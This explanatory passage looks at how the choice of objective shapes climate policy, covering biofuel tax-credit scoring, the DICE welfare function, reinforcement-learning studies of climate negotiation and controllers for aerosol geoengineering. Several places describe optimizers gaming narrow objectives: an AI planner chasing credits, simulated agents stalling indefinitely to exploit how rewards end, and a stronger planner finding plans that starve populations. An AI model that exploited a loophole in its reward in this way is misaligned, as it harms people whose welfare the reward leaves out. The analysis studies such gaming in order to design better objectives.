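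Soybean diesel shows how much money is involved. Figures from S&P Global, which publishes fuel price benchmarks, imply an *R* of about 25 without land-use change. Including land-use change would add 14.3 under the Energy Department's estimate, or 30.7 under the much higher estimate of 29.1 g/MJ that California's regulators use in their own fuel program.

| Treatment of land-use change | *R* | Credit per gallon |
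|---|---|---|
| Excluded, as the law requires | 25 | $0.50 |
| Energy Department estimate | 39.3 | $0.20 |
| California estimate | 55.7 | None |

The starting value of 25 is rounded to the nearest 5, so either credit could be off by about ten cents. A plant making 100 million gallons a year would gain roughly $30 million from the exclusion without changing its fuel. A buyer or an AI planner told to maximize credits would also have a reason to use more soybean oil, and the score would not include the effects of any extra plowing.

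Producers welcomed the change. In *Department of Energy Releases Updated GREET Model for 45Z Clean Fuel Production Tax Credit*, Neeley (2026) quotes Monte Shaw of the Iowa Renewable Fuels Association as saying the new model "moves away from flawed, unscientific assumptions about biofuels". The estimates do vary widely. In *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that how a model sorts land into categories, and which categories it treats as off limits, is among the strongest influences on ethanol's land-use score. Counting land-use change also raises a question of fairness, since a distiller in Iowa cannot control what a farmer in Brazil plows.

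In *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2017) modelled a national fuel standard with and without a term for emissions from indirect land-use change. Including the term cut cumulative emissions from 2007 to 2027 by a further 1.3 to 2.6 percent. They judged this reduction too small to justify its cost, though it amounts to 0.6 to 1.1 billion tons. Their result also concerns a standard that fuel companies must meet. If a tax credit omits the term, the government also pays for emissions savings that may not exist.

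Uncertainty about emissions from land-use change is a poor reason to count them as zero. For corn ethanol, the EPA estimates them at 26.3 g/MJ, California at 19.8, and the GREET version that Lark and colleagues examined at 7.4. The Energy Department's current figure is 5.75. The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, but all are above zero, so leaving out land-use change understates ethanol's emissions. A lawmaker worried about penalizing farmers too heavily could have chosen the lowest estimate.

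The exclusion also weakens a part of the credit meant to reward better farming. Distillers can lower *R* by buying corn from farmers who use approved practices, and farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication, estimates in one example that the credit on an acre's corn could be worth $98.80. Chen and Coppess (2026), in *The Clean Fuel Production Tax Credit (45Z), Part 2*, tested a preliminary version of the government's calculator for Illinois. Cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, earned the largest reductions of the four practices mapped, cutting the standard value of 6,295 grams per bushel by 1,174 to 3,137. Some cover crops also reduce corn yields, but the calculator ignores changes in yield. If a field produces less, other farmers have an incentive to make up the shortfall, perhaps on newly plowed land, and the law now keeps the resulting emissions out of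 the score too.

### Palm oil and waste oil

The European Union's 2018 renewable energy directive capped the contribution of food and feed crops to its transport targets, instead of adding a land-use estimate to each fuel's score. It also ordered a phase-out by 2030 for fuels with a high risk of indirect land-use change. Under a 2019 regulation, a crop counts as high-risk if it is spreading quickly and more than 10 percent of its expansion has been onto land rich in carbon, such as forest or peat. The European Commission put the share at 45 percent for palm oil and 8 percent for soybeans, so the phase-out applied to palm oil but not to soybean oil.

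This is a constraint, like the $3 million that the invented city reserved for buses. Regulators only need to know whether a crop's land-use emissions exceed a limit, not the exact amount. But a crop just under the limit faces no penalty for the land it does displace. Vegetable oils can also replace one another. If rapeseed oil replaces palm oil in fuel, food companies may buy the palm oil instead, and the plantations will keep selling it.

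Used cooking oil appears to avoid the problem, because nobody clears a forest to produce it. The EU has let countries count fuel made from it twice towards their transport targets, and the US model assigns it no land-use emissions. Both rules raise the value of used oil as a fuel ingredient, sometimes above that of fresh oil. Regulators and European fuel producers suspect that some traders have responded by selling virgin palm oil as used. The IRS notice repeats the US Treasury's concern that it cannot reliably tell imported used oil from palm oil. No one has established how common the practice is. Such mislabelling is fraud, and a wider boundary would not stop it, because a fuel's score depends on its declared ingredients and falsely labelled palm oil can escape any land-use rule.

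Since the start of 2026, fuel made from used oil earns the 45Z credit only if the oil comes from the United States, Canada or Mexico. This rule excludes the most suspect imports, along with any that are correctly labeled. The land-use exclusion may also reduce the incentive for domestic fraud, because fresh soybean oil no longer carries a land-use penalty that producers could avoid by labeling it as used oil.

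Genuine waste can also cause leakage. If a renderer used to sell old frying oil for animal feed and now sells it to a refinery, the feed maker needs another source of fat, which could be palm oil. A land-use score of zero is right only for oil that people would otherwise have thrown away.

Manure raises the same issue, and here the IRS tried to prevent gaming before it began. Fuel made from manure gas earns credit for the methane that the farm would otherwise have released, so a farm whose usual manure practices release more methane gets a better score. For existing farms, the notice bases the score on the practices used before the farm began processing its manure for gas, or before September 8, 2026, whichever came first. A new farm has no past practices, so its owner could choose the most polluting storage method in order to be paid for cleaning it up, much as some refrigerant plants made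 extra HFC-23 to burn. The IRS has withheld farm-specific scores from new farms until it finds a rule that does not reward this.

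## One welfare number: climate-economy models and AI policy search

A fuel's carbon score leaves out hunger and nitrate in drinking water. Economists who build integrated assessment models try to avoid such gaps by converting every effect they can value into one quantity, human welfare. The economist William Nordhaus introduced the best known of these models, DICE, in 1992. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US government has used DICE to calculate the social cost of carbon, an estimate of what society gains by avoiding a ton of emissions.

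### What DICE adds up

In yearly form, DICE maximizes

*W* = Σ *L*ₜ × *U*(*c*ₜ) ÷ (1 + ρ)ᵗ, where *U*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α).

Here *t* is the number of years from the start, and Σ sums the terms for every year. *L*ₜ is the world's population in year *t*, *c*ₜ is average consumption per person, and *U* converts that consumption into utility, or well-being. α sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. ρ, called the pure rate of time preference, discounts later people's utility solely because they live later. In the 2016 version, Nordhaus set α at 1.45 and ρ at 1.5 percent a year. With these values, an extra dollar adds 37 percent as much utility if it goes to someone twice as rich, and a given gain in utility counts 23 percent as much if it comes a century later.

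Climate change enters this sum only through consumption. Warming destroys a share of economic output, and cutting emissions uses up another share. People consume what remains after investment. If warming wipes out a species that nobody sells, *W* stays the same unless the modeller has put a dollar value on the loss.

### Discounting a century of damage

Economists usually express discounting as a yearly rate on money, *r*, which is roughly ρ + α*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. Damage of *D* dollars in *t* years counts today as *D* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ. For example, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $370 at 1 percent and about $20 at 4 percent. A project that costs $100 today and prevents that damage is worth the money only if the rate is below about 2.3 percent.

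With Nordhaus's 2016 values and growth of 2 percent a year, *r* is about 4.4 percent. Most of this, 2.9 percentage points, comes from α*g*, which reflects the assumption that people a century from now will be about seven times richer and will need the money less. If they turned out poorer than people today, *g* would be negative and this term would increase the weight of future damage. The other 1.5 points come from ρ, which does not depend on wealth.

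Economists disagree sharply about ρ. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government set it at 0.1 percent, to reflect only the chance that humanity dies out first. Stern argued that people should not count for less because they are born later. Nordhaus chose values that make the model match the returns people earn on investments. On this view, a generation that skips the $100 project and invests the money at 4 percent leaves about $5,000 after a century, which more than covers $1,000 of damage. But this helps the people harmed only if someone keeps the fund going for a hundred years and then pays them, and *W* includes no check that this happens.

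### Who disappears into the average

DICE calculates welfare as if everyone consumed the average amount. Suppose half the world's people consume $50,000 a year each and the other half $2,000. A policy raises each richer person's consumption by $1,500 and cuts each poorer person's by $1,000. Average consumption rises from $26,000 to $26,250, so *W* goes up, even though the poorer half's consumption has halved. If the model calculated utility for each group separately, using the logarithm of consumption (the α = 1 case), the poorer group's loss of utility would be about 23 times the richer group's gain, and *W* would fall.

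Splitting the world into regions doesn't necessarily solve this. RICE, Nordhaus's regional version of DICE, has traditionally multiplied each region's utility by a weight that is larger for richer regions. The weights make an extra dollar count about the same everywhere, which stops the optimizer from recommending enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones. With weights proportional to consumption, the policy in the example again raises total welfare. Gazzotti's doctoral thesis (2021) draws on empirical estimates of how climate damage and mitigation costs vary between regions, and examines how optimal policies affect inequality among them.

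Biswas and colleagues argue that a single objective favours dominant stakeholders and neglects outcomes such as biodiversity and human mortality. A modeller could reply that any climate policy trades one person's losses against another's gains, and that writing down one number makes those trade-offs explicit. A government that refuses to state its weights still applies them implicitly. For example, the invented city reserved $3 million for electric buses without putting a price on health, but given the table's figures for cleaner air, that choice makes sense only if a ton of carbon dioxide is worth less than $72.50. Anyone who dislikes the weights in a welfare function can change them and run the model again, which is how the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus became so precise.

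This is a good defense of stating weights, but it applies only to the outcomes in the formula. A reader can find ρ and object to it. If the modeller leaves out an outcome, its weight is zero, and the reader may not notice because no parameter represents it.

### Changing the reward in a small world

Economists normally solve these models with conventional numerical methods. A reinforcement learning agent can also solve them, with its reward replacing *W*. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the small climate-economy model AYS, which tracks only excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and a stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Without intervention, the model's economy stagnates on fossil fuels, and output falls from $70 trillion a year to $48 trillion. The researchers wanted the agent to reach a "green"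 state with no excess carbon and endless growth. In each simulated year, it could do nothing, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, halve economic growth, or do both.

They trained agents with three different rewards:

- The distance reward grew as the economy moved further from three limits: too much carbon, too little output and no renewable knowledge.
- The policy-cost reward was the same, but multiplied by one half in any year when the agent used one of the two policies and by one quarter when it used both.
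- The sparse reward paid 1 for reaching the green state, −1 for crossing the carbon or output limit, and nothing otherwise.

The three rewards led to different policies, but mostly after the first 50 years of the simulation. Until then, agents chose the same mix of actions under all three, using both policies together about three quarters of the time and cheaper renewables alone for the rest. After that, agents with the policy-cost reward chose to take no action as often as they could. Wolf and colleagues infer that the model has a natural bottleneck, so the choice of objective mattered little until the agent had more than one good option.

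The policy-cost reward also shows how easily a convenient formula can introduce a value judgment. It applies the same penalty for halving the growth of the whole economy as for halving the relative cost of renewables, though few governments would consider those equally painful.

*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) divided the AYS economy among up to eight agents. Each had its own output and renewable knowledge, but they shared one atmosphere. When every agent had the distance reward, they reached the green state in about 90 percent of runs, even if they started from different positions. The researchers call their choice of this reward "fairly arbitrary".

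Agents with the same type of reward could still fail to reach the green state when they faced different risks. In a two-agent version, the researchers reduced the damage that warming did to one agent's economy and left both reward functions unchanged. The more they reduced the damage, the more reward that agent collected compared with its partner, but the less often the pair reached the green state. With damage cut to a quarter, the agent behaved much like one trained only to maximize output. The researchers think it received too weak a signal about what carbon was doing.

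In the study's preprint, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) also made agents with different rewards compete. One new reward was for economic output alone, and another, deliberately extreme, was for carbon in the atmosphere. Pairs that included an agent rewarded for output still reached the green state sometimes, though far less often, because carbon damages output in AYS and cutting emissions can therefore increase that agent's reward. An agent rewarded for carbon cancelled out anything its partner did for the climate.

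These contests also exposed a loophole. A simulation and its rewards ended when the economy reached the green state, so without discounting, an agent with the distance reward could earn more by holding off the carbon-seeker indefinitely than by reaching the goal. The researchers countered this by discounting later rewards, which made endless delay less attractive. In DICE, by contrast, critics object to discounting because it gives less weight to future harm.

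### JUSTICE: two rewards and 22 policies

AYS is too simple to represent any actual region. JUSTICE, the model that Biswas and colleagues built, is much closer to the ones economists use. It takes its economy, climate damage and mitigation costs from RICE50+, a 57-region descendant of RICE, and its temperatures from FAIR, a fast climate emulator. Training 57 agents would have taken too much computing power, so each of the 12 agents represents a group of regions.

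Every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent picks what share of its emissions to cut and what share of its income to save, both in steps of 10 percentage points. It can see its own damage, costs, output and emissions, the global and regional temperature, and how much every agent cut the year before. All 12 agents then receive the same two rewards:

- 1 ÷ *T*, where *T* is global warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times
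- the sum of all regions' economic output, after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions

The training algorithm needs a single score, so the researchers scaled the two rewards and combined them as a weighted sum. They repeated the training with 100 weightings, from almost all the weight on temperature to almost all on output, and ran the whole procedure with 10 random seeds. Then they discarded every dominated policy, meaning any policy for which another did at least as well on both objectives and better on at least one. The 22 that remained approximate the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one objective means worsening the other.

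A weighted sum can miss part of this front. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but no weighting selects it, because its weighted score is always 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5. A search like the one in JUSTICE could therefore miss compromises that a government might prefer.

Biswas and colleagues examined three of the 22 policies closely. The "economic" policy produces the most output and the most warming. The "climate" policy starts with the lowest output but catches up with the RICE50+ solution after 2150 because it avoids more damage. The "compromise" policy loses slightly more output than RICE50+ in the near term but ends up ahead by hundreds of trillions of dollars. All three cut emissions early, whereas cuts in the RICE50+ solution don't peak until around 2150.

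Even so, the compromise policy passes 2°C of warming by the end of the 2100s and reaches about 3.5°C by 2300. A policy on the Pareto front can still be one that most governments would call a failure, because the front only shows that the search found no policy that was better on both counts.

The compromise policy also narrowly dominates the RICE50+ solution on average temperature and total output. This is weaker evidence for the AI method than it may seem, because RICE50+ maximizes a welfare function rather than either of those measures. The two models also calculate temperature differently. In the long run the RICE50+ path is cooler, which Biswas and colleagues attribute to the simpler climate model in RICE50+.

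Neither reward includes inequality, so it can serve as a held-out outcome, which researchers measure but leave out of the objective function to reveal side effects. Biswas and colleagues calculated the Gini index of emissions across the 12 regions, where 0 means that all regions emit the same amount and values near 1 mean that a few regions emit almost everything. The compromise policy had the lowest average index. In the RICE50+ solution, the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100. The researchers suggest that the climate policy was more unequal than the compromise because it may restrict developing countries that still need to grow, and that the economic policy was more unequal because it lets rich, high-emitting countries emit more.

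But an equal split of emissions is a poor test of fairness. The index gives every region the same weight, whatever its population. If one region has 200 million people and another has a billion, equal total emissions would mean five times as much per person in the less populous one. The index also ignores who pays for the cuts and who suffers from the warming. Biswas and colleagues agree that designing fair policies would require separate equity objectives, based on each region's damage and costs, and dividing the world into smaller regions.

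The two rewards omit several other things. Deaths, lost species and failed harvests count only to the extent that they reduce output or accompany a higher global temperature. The output reward adds up dollars without converting them to utility, so a dollar counts the same in the richest region as in the poorest. It also counts production whether or not anyone consumes it. Saving more raises later output, and neither reward directly penalizes an agent for saving 100 percent of its region's income and leaving people nothing to live on. DICE's formula rules out that plan because utility falls steeply as consumption approaches zero.

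The temperature reward is also odd because an agent loses less from further warming when the world is already hotter. Warming from 1°C to 1.5°C lowers 1 ÷ *T* by 0.33, but warming from 3°C to 3.5°C lowers it by only 0.05. Climate damage in the output reward partly offsets this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) mistakenly describes the temperature reward as the negative of the temperature, which would count every half degree equally. The slip is minor, but it shows how easily even a specialist can overlook a value judgment in a formula.

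Adding a second objective therefore widened the search but did not make it complete, which matters when multi-objective design is used as a safeguard. Biswas and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Their main finding, which the experiment supports well, is that the framing of the optimization problem strongly affects which policy looks best.

### Teaching simulated regions to negotiate

The agents in JUSTICE share their rewards, so none can gain at another's expense, but governments can. Suppose each of four identical countries could make a cut that costs it $3 billion and saves every country, itself included, $1 billion in climate damage. Each cut would save the group $4 billion, but the country making it would lose $2 billion. Whatever the others do, each country is better off leaving the cuts to them, which economists call free-riding.

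Zhang, Williams and colleagues built RICE-N to study how negotiation changes such behaviour (*AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, 2025). Each region is an agent whose reward is its own people's utility from consumption. It chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions, trades with other regions, and can tax their goods. Before each five-year step, the regions negotiate under one of two sets of rules, which Rawat describes in detail.

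Under Bilateral Negotiation, each region tells every other region how much it will cut and how much it wants the other to cut in return. A region that accepts several deals must meet the most demanding one. Under Basic Club, regions propose a minimum cut for members, and regions that stay out face tariffs proportional to how far they fall short. Both enforce accepted commitments by restricting what a region can do in the next step.

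Zhang and colleagues found that both sets of rules significantly slowed warming compared with no negotiation, with a small drop in production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. Rawat adds that the tariffs kept regions in the club in the cases tested, although a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones share money or technology. Under both sets of rules, each region still maximizes its own utility, and the improvement comes from changing what it can gain by holding out.

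Agents in RICE-N cannot break agreements, so the results don't show how much depends on enforcement. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*. They started with an environment from *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, 2025). Agents in that environment could not negotiate, and they invested less in cutting emissions than they would have under a simple coordinated plan.

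The new version has four identical agents and runs from 2016 to 2085. Each year, an agent chooses no, half or full effort on clean energy, methane and land use, and it can also spend money on protection against climate damage. Its reward is the negative of its climate damage and policy costs. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so going from 3°C to 3.5°C adds 17 times as much damage as going from 1°C to 1.5°C. In JUSTICE's temperature reward, by contrast, the penalty for the warmer half degree is a seventh of the penalty for the cooler one.

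Before choosing their actions, the agents can offer each other deals on methane. An agent that accepts a deal and then falls short pays a fixed penalty, which the researchers varied. The table shows the ranges over three training runs with medium climate damage. Rewards are negative because they represent costs, so a figure closer to zero is better. They exclude the penalties.

| Penalty for breaking a deal | Collective reward | Peak warming | Average effort promised (0 to 1) | Deals broken |
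|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.11 to 0.68 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47°C | 0.19 to 0.83 | 0 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.00 to 0.32 | 0 |

Without penalties, promises had no effect on anyone's reward, and the agents did worse than under a fixed plan in which all four made the same effort (−87.12). Moll-Elsborg and colleagues confirmed the reason by lowering one agent's effort in that plan. That agent's reward rose from −21.78 to −21.69, but the reward of each of the other three fell to −21.87, so the group's total reward fell. This small individual gain was enough to undermine cooperation.

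Low and medium penalties raised the collective reward above that of the equal-effort plan and reduced peak warming by almost a tenth of a degree. With high penalties, the agents kept every promise but promised little. The average effort they accepted was never above 0.32, and at least one agent accepted no deals. The penalty applied only to broken promises, so agents could avoid it by not making promises. A regulator who judged the treaty by its compliance rate would give the medium and high penalties the same perfect score.

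The evidence that high penalties did harm is weaker than the evidence that they led to timid commitments. Peak warming was almost the same as with medium penalties, so the loss came mainly from costs rather than extra warming. The best high-penalty run scored −85.71, close to the medium results. With only three runs, a single badly trained group of agents could account for much of the gap. The evidence that some penalty is better than none is stronger, because every run with a low or medium penalty beat every run without one.

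### What these worlds cannot show

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, not an evaluation of real policy. Their agents are identical, while real countries differ in wealth, exposure to damage and bargaining power. The Paris Agreement relies on public pledges, review and reputation, and no central authority can fine a country that falls short. The experiment supports the idea that penalties can be too weak or too strong, but it can't show what size of penalty would work between governments.

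Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, point out that a learned policy can only be as valid as the simulator behind it. However well an agent is trained, it cannot learn about a tipping point that the simulator lacks. They also say that the modeller chooses the objective. If AYS makes endless growth compatible with a clean atmosphere, an agent that reaches that state is evidence of how AYS works, but very little evidence of whether such growth is possible.

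Simulated regions also learn in a way no government can. Some of the AYS agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps, each representing a year, and the simulation restarted whenever a run ended. A government has only one history to learn from, and elections may replace its leaders every few years. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the drastic cuts in their policies, which begin in 2015, are politically and technically infeasible.

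It can also be hard to tell whether the objective or the learning algorithm caused a result. Wolf and colleagues trained four algorithms on the same rewards and got markedly different policies, and they had trouble getting one of the algorithms to learn a good policy. Rawat notes that for most methods in this field, "convergence" means only that training stopped changing the policy. It doesn't prove that the policy is the best available or that the agents have reached an equilibrium. Free-riding in these experiments may reflect the incentives, as Moll-Elsborg's test of a single defecting agent suggests, or it may partly reflect poor coordination during training.

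Weak optimizers also make narrow objectives look safer than they are. Whether JUSTICE's agents starved their populations to raise output depends on both the reward and how thoroughly the agents searched. A more capable AI planner with the same reward would be more likely to find such a plan, so a good result from a small neural network doesn't guarantee a good result from a stronger planner.

Researchers should be equally cautious about the discount factor, γ, and test several values, because a few percentage points in the annual discount rate matter a great deal over a century. In Moll-Elsborg's experiment, a reward 70 years away still counts for at least 80 percent of its value, compared with about 35 percent for utility at DICE's discount rate of 1.5 percent a year. Rawat found no work on reinforcement learning for economic policy that varies the discount factor over a realistic range.

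Simulations are more trustworthy for ruling plans out than for approving them. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz argue that people can identify a dangerous path more confidently than they can confirm an optimal one. If an objective leads an agent to a disastrous plan even in a simple model, the designers have a reason to change the objective before using it with a better model. If the agent behaves well, they learn much less, since the simple model may lack the outcome that the objective neglects.

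## Temperature targets for solar geoengineering and the controllers that pursue them

The models in the last section reduce the climate to little more than a temperature or a stock of carbon. Researchers who study solar geoengineering use much fuller models, which calculate rain, wind and sea ice in every part of the world. These models can show how an optimizer that pursues a temperature target affects the outcomes it ignores.

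### Why the old climate doesn't come back

In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide at altitudes up to about 20 kilometers. The gas turns into tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back to space, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. Smith and Wagner (2018) estimate that aircraft would have to lift hundreds of thousands to millions of tons a year.

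Carbon dioxide traps heat day and night in every season, but droplets reflect sunlight only when the sun is up, so they cool the tropics strongly and do nothing during the polar night. A uniform haze that restores the world's average temperature therefore leaves the tropics too cool and the poles too warm.

Dimming the sun reduces rain more than an equal amount of cooling from lower greenhouse gas levels would, because sunlight drives evaporation. In one widely used climate model, each degree of greenhouse warming adds 0.065 mm a day to average rainfall, and each degree of cooling from aerosols released at the equator removes 0.087 mm a day. Using the aerosols to cancel greenhouse warming would therefore leave average rainfall slightly lower than it was before the warming.

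The monsoons depend on a belt of tropical rain that moves toward the warmer hemisphere. In the same model, injecting only at 30°N moves the belt south by about four degrees of latitude (440 kilometers) for each degree of global cooling. Countries at its northern edge could lose much of their rain even if the global average temperature stayed on target.

Other harms do not depend on temperature. Carbon dioxide keeps dissolving in the oceans and making them more acidic, which threatens coral reefs. The droplets also absorb heat and warm the lower stratosphere over the tropics. In *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario*, Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026) list changes to ozone and to regional temperature and rainfall among the possible results. They also note that earlier comparisons found large differences between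 models.

### One plan for temperature, another for water

Early studies dimmed sunlight by a chosen amount in a model and observed the result. Ban-Weiss and Caldeira (2010), in *Geoengineering as an optimization problem*, started with a target climate instead. They doubled carbon dioxide from 390 to 780 parts per million in a climate model, then searched for the aerosol pattern that would come closest to restoring the original climate.

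The researchers ran five simulations, each with 10 million tons of sulfate spread differently across the latitudes, because simulating every possible pattern would have taken too long. Mixing two patterns produced roughly the average of their climates, with an error of about 4 percent for temperature and 16 percent for water. The researchers could therefore calculate the best mixture from the five runs and check it with a new simulation.

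They tried two objective functions. One was the root-mean-square change in land temperature, which is the square root of the average squared change across latitudes. The other was the same measure for precipitation minus evaporation, which is the water left to run off the land. For each objective, they found the best uniform haze and the best haze that could vary between the equator and the poles.

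| Aerosol plan | Temperature change removed | Water change removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for temperature, uniform | 90% | 67% |
| Best for temperature, thicker toward the poles | 94% | 51% |
| Best for water, uniform | 85% | 74% |
| Best for water, free to vary with latitude | 87% | 74% |

Thickening the haze toward the poles improved the temperature result by 4 percentage points and worsened the water result by 16. Any optimizer with temperature as its only objective would choose the thicker polar haze. The plans that were best for water also used less aerosol, because the water cycle is more sensitive to dimming than temperature is.

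Even under the aerosol plans that best restored the water balance, the balance around 15°N changed more than it had from doubled carbon dioxide alone. The score also averaged each band of latitude, so a drier place could cancel out a wetter one at the same latitude. When Ban-Weiss and Caldeira compared individual patches of land instead, the uniform plan removed only 64 percent of the water change, down from 74 percent.

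The study's simulations placed the aerosols exactly where intended, which no aircraft could do because winds spread the droplets. The model also left out changes in ocean currents and ozone. The study describes both objectives as somewhat arbitrary illustrations, so the exact percentages matter less than the conflict between the two goals.

### The standard controller, step by step

A fixed plan goes wrong if the climate responds differently from the model. A feedback controller is an algorithm that instead keeps adjusting an action according to the measured distance from a target, as a thermostat does. In *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives* (2017), Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues built the controller that many later studies use. It was designed to hold three temperature measures at their 2020 levels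 until 2099 under a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions.

Each measure is a global average of surface temperature, with a different weight for each latitude ψ. Global warming raises all three.

| Measure | Weight | What it tracks | Target | Typical miss over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₀ | 1 | Global average | 288.13 K (about 15°C) | 0.19°C |
| *T*₁ | sin ψ | North compared with south | 0.76 | 0.06°C |
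| *T*₂ | (3 sin²ψ − 1) ÷ 2 | Poles compared with equator | −5.98 | 0.04°C |

The weight for *T*₁ runs from −1 at the South Pole to 1 at the North Pole, so *T*₁ rises when the north warms faster. The weight for *T*₂ is 1 at both poles and −0.5 at the equator. Kravitz and colleagues added *T*₁ and *T*₂ because earlier simulations that restored only the global average temperature had cooled the north too much and left the poles too warm.

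The controller can change how much sulfur dioxide enters the stratosphere at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N. Different combinations make the resulting haze thicker everywhere, in one hemisphere, or toward the poles. Once a year, the controller calculates how thick the haze should be, measured as optical depth, and then how many tons of sulfur dioxide that requires at each latitude. At an optical depth of 0.1, the haze deflects about 10 percent of sunlight coming from straight overhead, although most of the deflected light still reaches the ground.

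For the global average, the calculation is

optical depth = 0.011 × *n* + 0.028 × *E* + 0.028 × *S*

where *n* is the number of years since 2020, *E* is how far *T*₀ was above its target in the latest year, and *S* is the sum of all such errors since the start.

The 0.011 × *n* term is the feedforward, a forecast, made before anyone measures an error, of how much haze is needed. Without geoengineering, the model warms by 0.0595°C a year in this scenario, and one unit of optical depth cools it by about 5.26°C. To offset the warming, the haze's optical depth has to rise by 0.0595 ÷ 5.26, or about 0.011, each year.

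The proportional term, 0.028 × *E*, responds to the latest error. It disappears as soon as the temperature is back on target, so by itself it could not correct a forecast that was always too low. The integral term, 0.028 × *S*, keeps growing as long as the world stays too warm, and it remains after the error has gone.

Suppose the controller is setting the injections for 2030. The previous year was 0.2°C too warm, and the errors since 2020 add up to 0.5:

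- Feedforward: 0.011 × 10 = 0.110
- Proportional term: 0.028 × 0.2 = 0.0056
- Integral term: 0.028 × 0.5 = 0.014
- Total optical depth: about 0.130

In these simulations, a million tons of sulfur dioxide a year produced an optical depth of about 0.0125. The controller would therefore inject about 10.4 million tons in 2030, compared with 8.8 million under the forecast alone. Thicker haze cools the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern, so the controller would also shift some of the haze south to keep *T*₁ near its target. If temperatures in 2030 were exactly on target, the proportional term would fall to zero but the integral term would stay at 0.014.

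The two multipliers of 0.028 are called gains. Larger gains would correct errors sooner, but the climate takes years to respond fully. A controller that reacted too strongly would keep adding haze after it had added enough, and the temperature would swing above and below the target.

### What the controller corrected and what it missed

Kravitz and colleagues' forecast greatly overestimated how much sulfur to inject in the Southern Hemisphere, because they based it on ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool properly. The controller reduced those injections and still met all three targets, although its formula contains nothing about the Southern Ocean. Feedback's great strength is that it can correct an error without representing the cause, but it works only for outcomes that have a target. The formula has no term for rainfall, so the controller would not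 correct a rainfall error, however large.

Several outcomes without targets did change. Because the targets were annual averages, the controller made up for weak cooling in the polar winter by overcooling the polar summer. September Arctic sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent. Average global rainfall fell below its 2020 level, but not below its preindustrial level.

For about 25 years, the tropical rain belt also sat farther south than in the scenario without geoengineering, even though the controller was holding *T*₁ steady. Kravitz and colleagues did not test whether this shift could be due to chance. But they advise anyone who wants to protect the rain belt to target its position directly, instead of using *T*₁ as a proxy.

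These results come from a single run of the controller, and none of the regional differences in temperature or rainfall was statistically significant. Small regional side effects could therefore be natural variation, which could also obscure real ones. The summer overcooling is more believable because it follows from the seasonal cycle of sunlight. Meeting the targets required 51 million tons of sulfur dioxide in the final year of the simulation. By then the haze had an average optical depth of 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 in simulations of the Pinatubo eruption.

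A controller of this kind responds to every departure from its target, whatever the cause. In *Studying Climate Intervention Scenarios with Data Science Methods*, Connolly (2025) fed temperature maps to a later version that aims for 1.5°C of warming. With the warming expected by 2035, it injected 0.43 million tons. Adding the temperature patterns of an El Niño (a natural warming of the tropical Pacific) and of a common shift in North Atlantic air pressure raised this by 65 percent, to 0.71 million tons. With the greater warming expected by 2045, the same patterns raised the amount by only 8 percent. After a simulated 2035 eruption the size of Pinatubo's, the controller injected nothing.

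Cutting back after an eruption is sensible because the eruption itself cools the planet. Responding to El Niño is more doubtful, because the warming usually fades within about a year and much of the extra haze would arrive too late. Connolly tested single maps without the controller's record of past errors, so the percentages describe its immediate reaction, not its behavior over a full deployment.

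### Searching for a better strategy

Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, searched a wider range of plans, with injection at the equator and at 15, 30 and 60 degrees in each hemisphere. Every plan had to cancel all the global warming since a reference period of 2008 to 2027. Among those plans, the optimizer minimized

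*J* = γ × (mean squared temperature change) + (1 − γ) × (mean squared rainfall change),

where γ is the weight on temperature, unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning. The researchers calculated both changes for small patches covering the whole Earth. Varying γ from 0 to 1 traces the Pareto front between temperature and rainfall. A weighted sum can miss compromises, as it did with the three policies in the last section, but not here, because both terms are squares of quantities that vary in proportion to the injections.

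When temperature carried most of the weight, the optimizer put nearly all the sulfur at the equator and at 60 degrees north and south. Plans that left the tropics too warm and the poles too cold kept rainfall closest to the reference period. Between these extremes, the researchers found a plan that should match Kravitz's strategy on temperature and do detectably better on rainfall, at least when the cooling reaches about 1°C.

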